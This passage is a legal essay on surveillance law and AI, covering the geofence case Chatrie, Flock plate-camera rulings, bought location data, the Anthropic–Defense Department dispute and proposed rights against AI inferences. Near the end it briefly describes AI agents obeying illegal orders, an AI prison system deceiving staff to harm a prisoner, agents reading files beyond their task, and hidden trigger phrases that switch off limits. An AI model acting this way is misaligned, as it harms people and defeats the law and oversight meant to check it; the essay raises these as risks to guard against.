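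Movements in public had little protection either. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police followed a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin using a hidden radio beeper. The court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements. But in a 2012 case in which police had tracked a car by GPS for four weeks, five of the nine justices thought that such tracking invaded privacy.

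Under what lawyers call the mosaic theory, many observations that are harmless one by one can together amount to a search. A neighbour who sees a woman enter a hospital once learns little, but a record of all her trips for a month may show that she is having chemotherapy and has stopped going to work. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly about census answers in 1983.

### A week of phone records

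In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended this protection to records held by phone companies. A man who confessed to a series of shop robberies had identified 15 accomplices and given investigators some of their phone numbers, according to the UNC School of Government's summary of the case. Prosecutors then obtained Timothy Carpenter's location records with court orders that required less than probable cause. The records showed which phone masts his phone had used and placed him near several robberies.

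In a five-to-four opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts, the Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of phone location records was a search (McCubbin 2018, *Summary*). People carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political meetings, and phone companies keep this data on everyone, so police can look back at what a person did before anyone suspected him. The majority refused to apply the third-party doctrine because the records reveal so much and people can hardly avoid creating them. It left open whether obtaining less than seven days of data is also a search.

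### How Google found three names

*Chatrie*, decided in 2026, arose from a robbery on 20 May 2019, when a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and cameras showed that he had come from the direction of a church next door and seemed to be talking on a phone. Police had no suspect, so they applied for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were inside a marked area at a given time. They drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union.

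Google could answer because of Location History, a feature that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. More than 500 million people had switched it on. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes three steps, all under one warrant:

| Step | What Google gave the police | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions inside the circle, without names, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after | 19 |
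| 2 | Positions inside and outside the circle, without names, over two hours | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area straight afterwards. Investigators later found nearly $100,000 in bands signed by a teller and obtained a confession.

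The case shows a geofence warrant at its most useful, though the justices noted some uncertainty about how often such warrants work. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

### Why two hours were enough

The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little about a person's life. A single stop at a doctor's office, for example, does not show why someone went. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the majority opinion, answered that even one visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can be private. Police could also use a geofence to find out who attended a political rally.

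She added that the Fourth Amendment has never depended on how much the police learn. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still conducted a search. This comparison is less convincing, because everyone agrees that a home is protected, whereas the justices were deciding whether location data from a short period are protected at all.

Her best argument is that the police choose the two hours afterwards, from a complete record. A time limit protects people very little if officers can look back and pick the hours that interest them. It would also be easy to evade, because an officer allowed six hours of data without a warrant could request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12.30 to 6.30 p.m.

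The government conceded that tracking someone into a private home would probably be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. The concession weakened its case, because officers can't know where a phone has been until they see its location data.

The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location, since only about a third of Google's account holders used Location History. The majority replied that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell users in that prompt how often it would record their location. More generally, the majority held that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

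Judges no longer need the mosaic theory to protect a phone's location history, because the Fourth Amendment protects even a small piece of that record. They still need it to protect information whose individual pieces are unprotected, such as sightings of a car on a public road.

### The dissent and the question of bank records

Justice Samuel Alito thought the majority had abandoned the limits the Court set in 2018. He noted that the data covered two hours instead of a week, that the circle surrounded a public place, and that a phone works without Location History. He compared Google to the bank in the 1976 case because Google used its customers' data for its own business, including advertising.

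He also asked where the new rule ends. Police can still obtain bank records without a warrant, even though those records can show which church someone donates to and whether they see a psychiatrist. He wondered whether police now need a warrant for Amazon purchases, Google searches or app payments. This is his strongest point, because the majority's reasoning about ordinary phone use seems to cover all three, but the majority did not say so and left the 1976 decision in place.

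Gorsuch voted with the majority but rejected its reasoning. He asked why obtaining an hour or two of location data invades privacy when an officer could have followed Chatrie for just as long without it counting as a search. A good answer is that an officer has to choose in advance whom to follow, while Google's database covered everyone who had turned the feature on.

Gorsuch would have relied on property rights instead. Chatrie could edit and delete his Location History, and Google's terms called it "your" information, so Gorsuch considered it one of Chatrie's "effects". That approach gives a clear answer for an online diary or an email account, but not for photographs of a passing car taken by someone else's camera.

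Alito also complained that the ruling concerned an obsolete technique. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. This change ended the main use of the method almost a year before the court ruled. But police can still ask other companies for location data, and the ruling will apply to those requests.

### Whether a geofence warrant is specific enough

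The justices decided only that the police had conducted a search. They left it to the federal appeals court in Virginia to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Chatrie compares the first step to a general warrant, the kind of unlimited search order that the Fourth Amendment was meant to prevent. Police had no reason to suspect any of the 19 users, most of whom were presumably bystanders. In 2024 another federal appeals court accepted this argument in *United States v. Smith*, because Google had to search its whole database to find the few phones in the area. The government replies that police had probable cause to believe Google held information that would help solve the crime. The request was much narrower than the German search for "sleepers", because it began with an actual robbery.

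The second and third steps are harder to defend. The warrant did not specify how officers would "attempt to narrow down the list". They first requested further data on all 19 users and reduced the number only because Google insisted. For three of the nine users in the second step, the data showed trips to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least these two steps were unconstitutional. A magistrate could correct the problem by approving each step separately, which would delay the police a little but still let them find the robber.

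### Flock's number-plate cameras

The company Flock runs a network of cameras that photograph passing cars and store their number plates with the time and place. Police can search the records of cameras far outside their own area. In May 2025, Texas authorities searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who they said had ended her own pregnancy, according to Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. The sheriff said they were worried about her safety.

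On 1 October 2026 Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, ruled that a warrantless search of Flock's network was unconstitutional. A deputy had seen a car with California plates on a highway and looked it up in the company's database. He entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, although he knew nothing about the car except that its plates were from California, according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026).

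The database returned more than 50 sightings from one month, including a short trip to the California-Arizona border. The deputy stopped the driver for following another car too closely, told her that such trips usually meant drug trafficking, and held her until a police dog arrived. Prosecutors charged her with possessing methamphetamine with intent to distribute. Hill found both the database search and the prolonged stop unlawful, and excluded all evidence gathered after the search began (Constantin (2026), in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*).

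Hill reasoned that people may expect a friend to mention seeing them drive past a shop, but do not expect a stranger to log their car's movements for 30 days and share the log with police across the country. She called the network "indiscriminate mass surveillance" because it records every passing car, not just those of suspects.

Most judges disagree with Hill, including judges in three other federal courts in Oklahoma. A federal judge in California held in September that searching Flock's database is not a search under the Fourth Amendment. In late November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, expressly rejected Hill's reasoning. He wrote that the cameras provide only a "snapshot" of a car on a public road, and that judges may not speculate about what Flock will be able to do later. Flock said it expected an appeal to overturn Hill's ruling, but there were apparently no reports of an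 appeal by late November.

Both sides can use *Chatrie*. The majority distinguished the 1983 beeper case partly because phones go into private buildings. Flock's cameras record only cars on roads. Flock's records are also much sparser: Location History could log a phone about 21,600 times in 30 days, more than 400 times as often as Flock recorded this car. But Flock's records cover everyone and include past movements, the features that worried the justices most. Lewis's point about snapshots is also weaker if officers can choose them from a month of stored records, as fifty were enough to reconstruct a journey halfway across the country.

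Several rulings on license plate readers depend on how dense the camera network is. A federal judge upheld Norfolk, Virginia's 176 cameras because the network was not extensive enough to be unconstitutional (The Record's *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city*). The residents who sued said they will appeal (the Institute for Justice's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision Upholding Norfolk's License Plate Reader*, 2026). In San Jose, California, a judge tentatively sided with the city, which has about 500 cameras (KTVU's *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit*).

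This approach follows from the mosaic theory, but it gives police little guidance. A city could add cameras one at a time without knowing which one makes the network unconstitutional. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a federal judge in the Northern District of Ohio called a warrantless plate search "a close and difficult constitutional question". In a ruling from the same district, excerpted on a legal blog under the title *N.D.Ohio*, the court let prosecutors use the evidence but warned that it was at risk without a warrant. The searches the court compared had returned from two images to 2,500 results.

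Congress could settle the matter by statute. Around the time of Hill's ruling, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban license plate readers (TechSpot's *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional*).

### Buying the data instead

*Chatrie* concerned data that police compelled a company to hand over. Many phone apps pass location data to brokers, who sell it to advertisers and government agencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy such data. It said it had allowed searches of Americans' location data five times in two and a half years.

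Buying location data gives police the same record of a person's movements as a court order would. Supporters of these purchases argue that the government should be able to buy what any company can, but police, unlike advertisers, can arrest people. The majority in *Chatrie* wrote that phone users do not share private information in a way that lets others freely pass it on to the government. This passage supports requiring a warrant for purchases too, although the Supreme Court has not decided the question. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to restrict these purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

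### Analysing what the state already holds

American law mostly regulates how the state obtains information. If the state obtained it lawfully, analyzing it later is usually not another search. The German court, by contrast, treats automated analysis as a separate interference. According to *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), the ruling on Norfolk's cameras, courts have "almost uniformly" held that neither keeping nor querying a database of license plate photographs is a search.

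This gap matters especially for AI because, under the usual American approach, police would not need a warrant to run a program that combines parking fines, plate sightings, old witness statements and public social media posts into profiles of people. A judge could use the mosaic theory to treat the combined profile as a search. Hill's ruling comes close to this by applying the Fourth Amendment to the query itself, but hers is so far a minority view.

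### When unlawful evidence still counts

American judges enforce the Fourth Amendment mainly by excluding evidence obtained in violation of it from the trial. Under the good-faith exception, prosecutors may still use the evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later turns out to be invalid. The trial judge in Chatrie's case found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the location data. Alito put the chances of the evidence being excluded at "virtually zero", even after Chatrie's victory in the Supreme Court.

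The exception makes sense for an officer who relied on a warrant that a magistrate should not have issued, since punishing that officer would hardly improve police conduct. But it weakens the rule especially for new technology. No court has ruled on a new method when police first use it, so they can often say they acted reasonably. In the Oklahoma case, the deputy had no warrant to rely on.

Excluding evidence also helps only the people prosecutors charge. The other users in the circle around the credit union had no trial at which to object, and may not know that Google gave the police their data.

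### Proving that one was watched

People who have not been charged can sue, but a federal court will hear them only if they have standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury of their own. This is hard to show when surveillance is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let intelligence agencies intercept foreigners' communications without a warrant for each target. They often spoke to people abroad who were likely targets, and some had begun travelling to meet them in person.

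The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four. Alito wrote for the majority that an injury must be "certainly impending", and that the challengers were only guessing that the government would intercept their conversations. He held that they could not create an injury by spending money to avoid surveillance they merely feared. The ruling keeps suits based only on suspicion out of court, but it also makes surveillance programmes harder to challenge when the government hides them well.

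The government had told the justices that prosecutors would notify defendants if they used evidence from this surveillance, and that defendants could then challenge the law. Prosecutors had not been giving this notice and started only later in 2013. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, reviewed British bulk interception without requiring the complainants to prove that Britain had intercepted their messages.

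### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

These gaps became the subject of a public dispute in February 2026, when the Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic allow it to use the company's AI model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the demand in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that if mass surveillance of Americans was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up with AI. As an example, he said the government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

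The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same day that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. On this view, a promise to obey the law was enough, and a supplier had no reason to add its own restrictions.

The two sides may have meant different things by surveillance. The department was broadly right about tapping Americans' phones, which normally requires a judge's approval. Amodei had a stronger case about data the government buys, because neither Congress nor the Supreme Court had required a warrant for it. Privacy statutes and the department's intelligence rules impose some limits, but the executive can change its own rules.

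After the refusal, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California provisionally blocked these measures, finding they were probably retaliation for the company's speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. The lawsuits concerned how the government may treat a supplier and did not address which surveillance the Fourth Amendment allows.

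OpenAI, a competitor, reached its own agreement with the department. In early March it announced additional wording that ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This wording would have been largely unnecessary if existing law had clearly prohibited the practice. A contract also protects people less than a constitutional right does, because the company and the department can agree to change it, and the people whose data the department buys probably could not enforce it.

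## Whether courts could extend these rights to more capable AI

Governments may soon use AI in ways that the rulings so far did not directly address. For example, a language model could read all police files and public posts to infer what people believe or intend, teams of AI agents could follow many people at little cost, and AI could decide on visas or benefits in place of officials. Judges could approach each use as the German court approached spyware in 2008, by looking for a gap in existing rights and filling it with a new right or a stricter test.

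### Inferring beliefs and intentions

Police might ask a language model to read everything in their files and everything residents post publicly, and to list anyone who hates the government or might turn violent. In Germany, the right to informational self-determination already covers this. Under the 2023 severity scale, police would need an identifiable danger before they started, so they could not run such searches routinely. The European Convention also helps, since it protects data about political opinions more strongly than ordinary data. American law offers much less protection, because reading public posts and lawfully held files is usually not a search.

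Suppose police know that one member of a group of 300 activists is preparing to burn down a power station. This identifiable danger meets the threshold for analysing suitable files, but the threshold does not settle what a model may conclude about the other 299 members. German judges protect a person's feelings and innermost thoughts absolutely, so officers who find them in a copied diary must delete them. A model could infer much the same things from bus journeys, book orders and changes in how someone writes, although none of those records is intimate by itself.

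A court could close this gap by basing protection on what the state learns rather than how it learns it. An inference about someone's innermost convictions would then get the same protection as a diary entry that states them. Article 9 of the European Convention supports this approach, because it guarantees freedom of thought and lets states restrict only how people manifest their beliefs.

Intentions need a different rule, because police have to infer what someone plans to do in order to stop an attack. Courts could start from the German judgment of 2016, which allowed early surveillance if a person's own conduct created a specific probability of an attack. Under the same condition, police could use a model to infer a planned attack from the purchase of explosives, but not from criticism of the government or regular visits to a mosque.

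### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a right that directly addresses the conclusions others draw about people from their data. They argue that European data protection law gives people some control over the data that go into an analysis, but very little over how others use those data to evaluate them. The CJEU has held that this law is not meant to ensure that decisions are accurate. Someone who disputes an assessment must rely on the law of the relevant field, such as immigration or employment.

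Their proposed right would cover "high-risk inferences", meaning conclusions that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and hard-to-verify predictions or opinions used for important decisions. Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, an organisation would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis, why the inferences are relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person affected could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. A German law that set similar requirements for credit scoring from 2010 is no longer in force.

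The proposal builds on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which does not govern police work against crime. A constitutional court could still adopt the test as part of its proportionality review. The German judges partly did so in 2023, when they required suitable data and written reasons for including each dataset.

Requiring proof of reliability would probably have the greatest effect. Developers can compare predicted burglaries with later reports, but nobody has a reliable record of what thousands of people secretly believe. A state could therefore hardly prove that a model guesses beliefs correctly, and the test would effectively ban using such guesses for important decisions.

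The right to challenge an inference afterwards protects people less in police work, because they seldom learn that software has assessed them. The check before use therefore matters more, and the police should not carry it out alone. Wachter and Mittelstadt likewise say that the organisation that wants to use the data should not be the only one to judge proportionality.

### Brain data in Chile

Chile has already put a right against some inferences into its constitution. A 2021 amendment requires the law to especially protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped initiate the amendment, bought an Insight headset, which records the brain's electrical activity, from the American company Emotiv. Because he used a free account, he could not export his recordings, which the company kept in its cloud.

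Girardi sued. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms, and that the data it used for research counted as statistics because it had anonymised them. On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court of Chile unanimously ordered the company to delete his data, a ruling that Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, calls the first of its kind. The judges held that research on such data requires specific consent, which customers do not give just by accepting a product's terms. They also told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset.

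The ruling dealt clearly with stored recordings. It did not settle how the law should treat scores or profiles that software derives from them, according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*. In 2024 the health authority concluded that Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use, and so fell outside the authority's ordinary jurisdiction. In April 2026, four and a half years after the amendment, a bill with detailed rules had passed the Senate but was still in committee in the lower house.

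Some commentators think ordinary privacy law could have led to the same order. But Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, consider existing data protection law inadequate because it deals with isolated data and not the information inferred from them. Brain recordings may also identify nobody at first but reveal whose they are once combined with other data.

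This criticism is sound, but it applies to much more than brain data. A state that wants to know what people think is more likely to run a language model on their messages than to persuade them to wear headsets that record brain signals. A right that covers only brain signals would not protect against this, but a right against unjustified inferences about a person's thoughts would cover both methods.

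### Following thousands of people

If it takes 20 officers to watch one person around the clock, a force with 2,000 surveillance officers can watch 100 people and has to choose them carefully. AI agents could follow people through cameras, number-plate records and public posts, and write a daily report on each. If that cost ten euros a day per person, following 10,000 people for a year would cost 36.5 million euros.

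European privacy rights apply to each of the 10,000, so the police would need a clear legal basis and a sufficient reason in each case. The German IT-system right would also apply if the agents hacked a device, including one with an AI assistant on it. In the United States, obtaining a phone's location history now counts as a search, but most judges still let police look up a car in a license plate database without a warrant.

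None of these rules limits how many people the state may follow at once, because the cost of following people used to keep the number low. Rohrbach argues that automated analysis needs limits based on human rights because human limits are becoming obsolete. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues more generally that legal rules written for people may be inadequate for acts that are harmless when a person performs them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI.

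A new test would have to assess the surveillance programme as a whole. Parliament would set a maximum number of targets, and the agency would have to justify the total as well as each name. Such a limit would also counter a trend that *Palantir als Türöffner für die Dystopie* (Singelnstein and Dankenbring, 2026) describes, in which police control begins earlier and earlier, before any concrete danger arises. The cheaper it is to watch someone, the more tempting it becomes to watch people who might only become suspects later.

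Judges could build this test from existing case law. The German court considers how many people a measure affects, and treats an analysis as mild if officers could realistically have done the same work by hand. The US Supreme Court tries to preserve the degree of privacy people had from the government in 1791, when no government could have followed 10,000 people day and night. A court could therefore require stronger grounds for surveillance that human staff could not carry out. A state could try to avoid the rule by hiring more officers, but parliament would have to approve the money and the public would probably notice.

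### Decisions without an official

When an AI system refuses a visa or a benefit, the person affected already has some rights. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The SyRI judgment suggests that a system must also be open enough for claimants to contest its results. Visa applicants are in a weaker position because states have wide discretion over whom they admit. In a 2014 case about Dutch residence permits, the CJEU held that applicants could not use data protection law to obtain the legal analysis in their files.

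But Article 22 is ordinary legislation and allows exceptions, including for decisions that a statute authorises with suitable safeguards. An agency could try to avoid it by having an official sign hundreds of automated refusals a day. The right that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose would also cover partly automated decisions, because they think the risk to private life does not depend on how much of the decision is automated.

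A constitutional right to a human decision would therefore have to specify what the human must do. The official would need enough time, information and authority to reach a different result from the AI's, and would have to give reasons under their own name. The EU judges required part of this for air passengers when they ruled that an official must examine every match individually.

The case against a right to a human decision is that officials can be slow, inconsistent and prejudiced, and every week of delay hurts a claimant with no income. A narrower right would require a human decision only before a refusal. If an agency receives 100,000 applications and AI immediately approves 80,000 clear cases, officials can decide the other 20,000. At half an hour each, that takes 10,000 hours instead of 50,000. The agency would still have to compare approval rates between groups, because if the AI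 quickly approves only some kinds of applicant, everyone else is at a disadvantage.

### Harm spread over a population

Courts usually protect a person whose rights the state has infringed. If AI agents make every resident slightly less willing to join a demonstration, each person's loss looks small compared with preventing an attack, and few Americans could show standing. Kelber (2026), in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, describes the harm as a double shift of power, from citizens to the state and from the state to private companies. Such a shift is difficult to express as an injury to one complainant.

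Some courts have found ways around the problem. Germans can challenge a statute directly, and Dutch organisations can sue on behalf of the public. In its 1983 census ruling, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also counted the damage to democracy as a reason for protecting data.

These methods help less when the state does not use personal data. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite the example of a shopping trolley that suggests products based on what is already in it, without identifying the customer. Police software could similarly send more patrols to a street because of past crime reports. Residents would face more stops, although the software never processed their names. They would have to rely mainly on equality law, and a court could help them by requiring the police to record and compare stops by area and ethnic group.

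### Models without a fixed purpose

Purpose limitation is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The same model can translate a seized letter and rank people by how dangerous they seem, and its developer may not have had either task in mind.

Courts can regulate each use of an AI model separately. A statute could allow officers to use it to translate messages and find passages in a case file, but forbid them to ask it to assess someone's character. A statute that names no tasks would need the strictest threshold, because it would also permit the most intrusive tasks.

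These rights are harder to extend to AI agents because agents choose their own intermediate steps. An officer who tells an agent to find a suspect may not expect it to read the medical records of the suspect's sister. A rule that covers only the officer's instruction would not be enough. The agent should be able to open only files that the officer could lawfully open for that purpose, and the system should log every file the agent reads.

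### Private vendors and secrecy

Police forces have understandable reasons to buy a finished platform, because their own computer systems have grown more complicated over the years and they face pressure to analyse data faster. But Esposito and Egbert (2026), in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität*, warn that forces can become dependent on the supplier, its technology and the structures that develop around it. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, add that this happens whichever country the supplier comes from.

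Baden-Württemberg's police technology agency signed its contract with Palantir on 20 March 2025, according to a government answer to the state parliament. The police needed a law before they could use the software, and the campaign group IMI reports that parliament did not hold the first reading until early October. By then, the contract gave the state a reason to pass the law.

Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff also argue that such software removes bureaucratic friction that checks the state. An officer who requests a file from another authority must give a reason, and a colleague there can refuse. If the officer can open the file on the platform with a click, both checks disappear. A legislature can restore them by requiring a second person to approve sensitive searches, although this slows the searches, and the police bought the platform for its speed.

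A court can also hold the state responsible if its supplier will not explain the software, as the judges did in the SyRI case. That would give agencies a reason to demand access for independent experts before signing a contract. Kelber calls for open systems that outsiders can check.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. An AI system that searches files needs no microphone in a flat or officer across the street, so people have little reason to suspect it. The EU's AI Act does not apply if a state uses the system exclusively for national security. Judges can examine a secret system in private, but only once someone has brought a case. For systems that outsiders do not know about, a court would have to require oversight by an independent body with technical staff and access to complete logs. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set a precedent in 2020 when it required continuous independent oversight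 of foreign intelligence.

### Judges making policy

Parliaments can hold hearings, hire engineers and quickly correct a mistake, and voters can replace their members, whereas judges see one dispute at a time. In the headset case, the judges wanted the authorities to examine the device before anyone in Chile sold or used it, but the health authority later found that it did not ordinarily regulate such products. *La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas* (Bravo Alliende, 2024) discusses the ruling as a question of how far judges should defer to expert agencies.

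This objection is strongest when judges choose a technical design themselves, and weaker when they only require the state to justify its own choice. A court can reject a fraud model because the agency has never measured its errors, even if the court doesn't know the best possible error rate. It could also require parliament to decide whether police may follow 500 people or 5,000, and to explain why that number is necessary.

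### Courts that rule years later

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the independent evaluator METR reported that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. METR tested mostly software tasks. GFF waited more than three years for a ruling on Hesse's first law. If METR's trend continued for three years, the length would double ten times, and models could complete tasks about 1,000 times as long. The trend may not last, and it does not directly measure surveillance, but a court could easily end up reviewing a system that the police have long since replaced.

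*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself. Judges can make their rulings last longer by basing thresholds on what a system reveals about people, since these still apply after an update, when a rule about a particular program may be obsolete. The German court also reviews everything a statute permits, so it can consider the use of more capable systems before the police buy them.

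This does not help people during the years before the ruling. An interim order can, as one did by suspending the German census in 1983, but judges will be more reluctant to suspend a system that might prevent killings. A milder solution would be for powers to use AI to expire after, say, two years unless parliament renews them based on an independent evaluation. The state would then have to produce evidence regularly, even if nobody had sued. Parliaments could also require new approval whenever an update lets the software draw new kinds of conclusions, though someone outside the police would have to decide when that had happened.

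### Officials who can refuse

Constitutional rights also depend on the people who carry out orders. An officer told to bug an opposition politician's flat may refuse, out of conscience or fear of prison. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out that a would-be dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants. They worry that governments could replace these people with "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever directs them and obey the law only when breaking it would harm that person too much.

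The danger extends beyond coups. In one example, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under an American civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same, he could not sue it, because the statute applies only to a "person". The medical staff would not be liable because the system had deceived them, and the state would be immune. Legislators could provide compensation by making the state liable, but that would not restore the prisoner's eyesight.

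O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to use only agents that refuse illegal orders and use only legal means to carry out lawful ones. The law would give such agents duties but not rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, explains that it is based on the law of agency, which assumes that someone who acts for another person must still obey the law.

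O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that the US Congress could use funding to require agencies to show, in a specified test, that their AI agents follow the law before deploying them. For instance, an agent that helps select tax returns for audit would have to refuse to single out the president's opponents.

Lack of legal knowledge is no longer the main obstacle to AI agents that follow the law, since an OpenAI model earned several top grades in law school exams as early as 2025. It is harder to prove that an agent will behave the same way when nobody is testing it, and that it has no secret phrase that switches off its limits. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports further doubts, including that someone must decide whether an agent should follow the wording of a law or its purpose, and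 that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. But few workshop participants disputed that the threat of liability deters government AI agents less than human officials.

Another weakness is that thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas officials have different consciences. If an agency removes the limits from that model, no colleague remains to object. A government that uses such agents should therefore still need a human's approval for its most coercive acts, such as arrests.

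An agent that follows the law cannot protect people from surveillance that the law allows. If the police may buy location data without a warrant, the agent will analyse the data. The proposal for law-following agents therefore makes court rulings more important. An agent could check whether the facts in a file meet a defined threshold, such as an identifiable danger, more consistently than it could decide for itself whether an intrusion into private life is proportionate.

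### What a minister must be able to explain

Parts of a constitution other than individual rights can also limit AI. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, argues that Germany's rules on how the branches of government work together set standards for police software. The government must answer to parliament for what its authorities do, which requires understanding how the products they use work. Nicklas warns that this accountability could become meaningless because the government knows too little about these products.

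The argument has a basis in older scholarship. Von Achenbach (2017), in *Parlamentarische Informationsrechte und Gewaltenteilung in der neueren Rechtsprechung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, explains that how effectively parliament can act against the government depends on what it knows about the executive. If a minister cannot say why a system picked out 3,000 people, parliament cannot judge whether the police acted properly.

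Parliamentary accountability avoids some of the problems of individual rights. Members of parliament can ask about harms to a whole population without identifying a victim, and they can ask before the police start using a system. Binder, Kliche-Behnke and Weirauch (2026) filed a motion in Baden-Württemberg's parliament asking the government about alternatives to Palantir. They cited moves by France's domestic intelligence service to stop using the company's software.

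Deciding how much a government must understand about the AI it uses is difficult. Even developers cannot fully explain how a large language model reaches a particular answer, so a strict standard would rule out all such models, including those that only translate letters. A more workable standard would require the minister to know which data the system uses, what officers may ask it, how often it is wrong and who can change it. The majority in parliament usually supports the government and may not press for answers, so an unpopular minority would still need a right that it can enforce in court.
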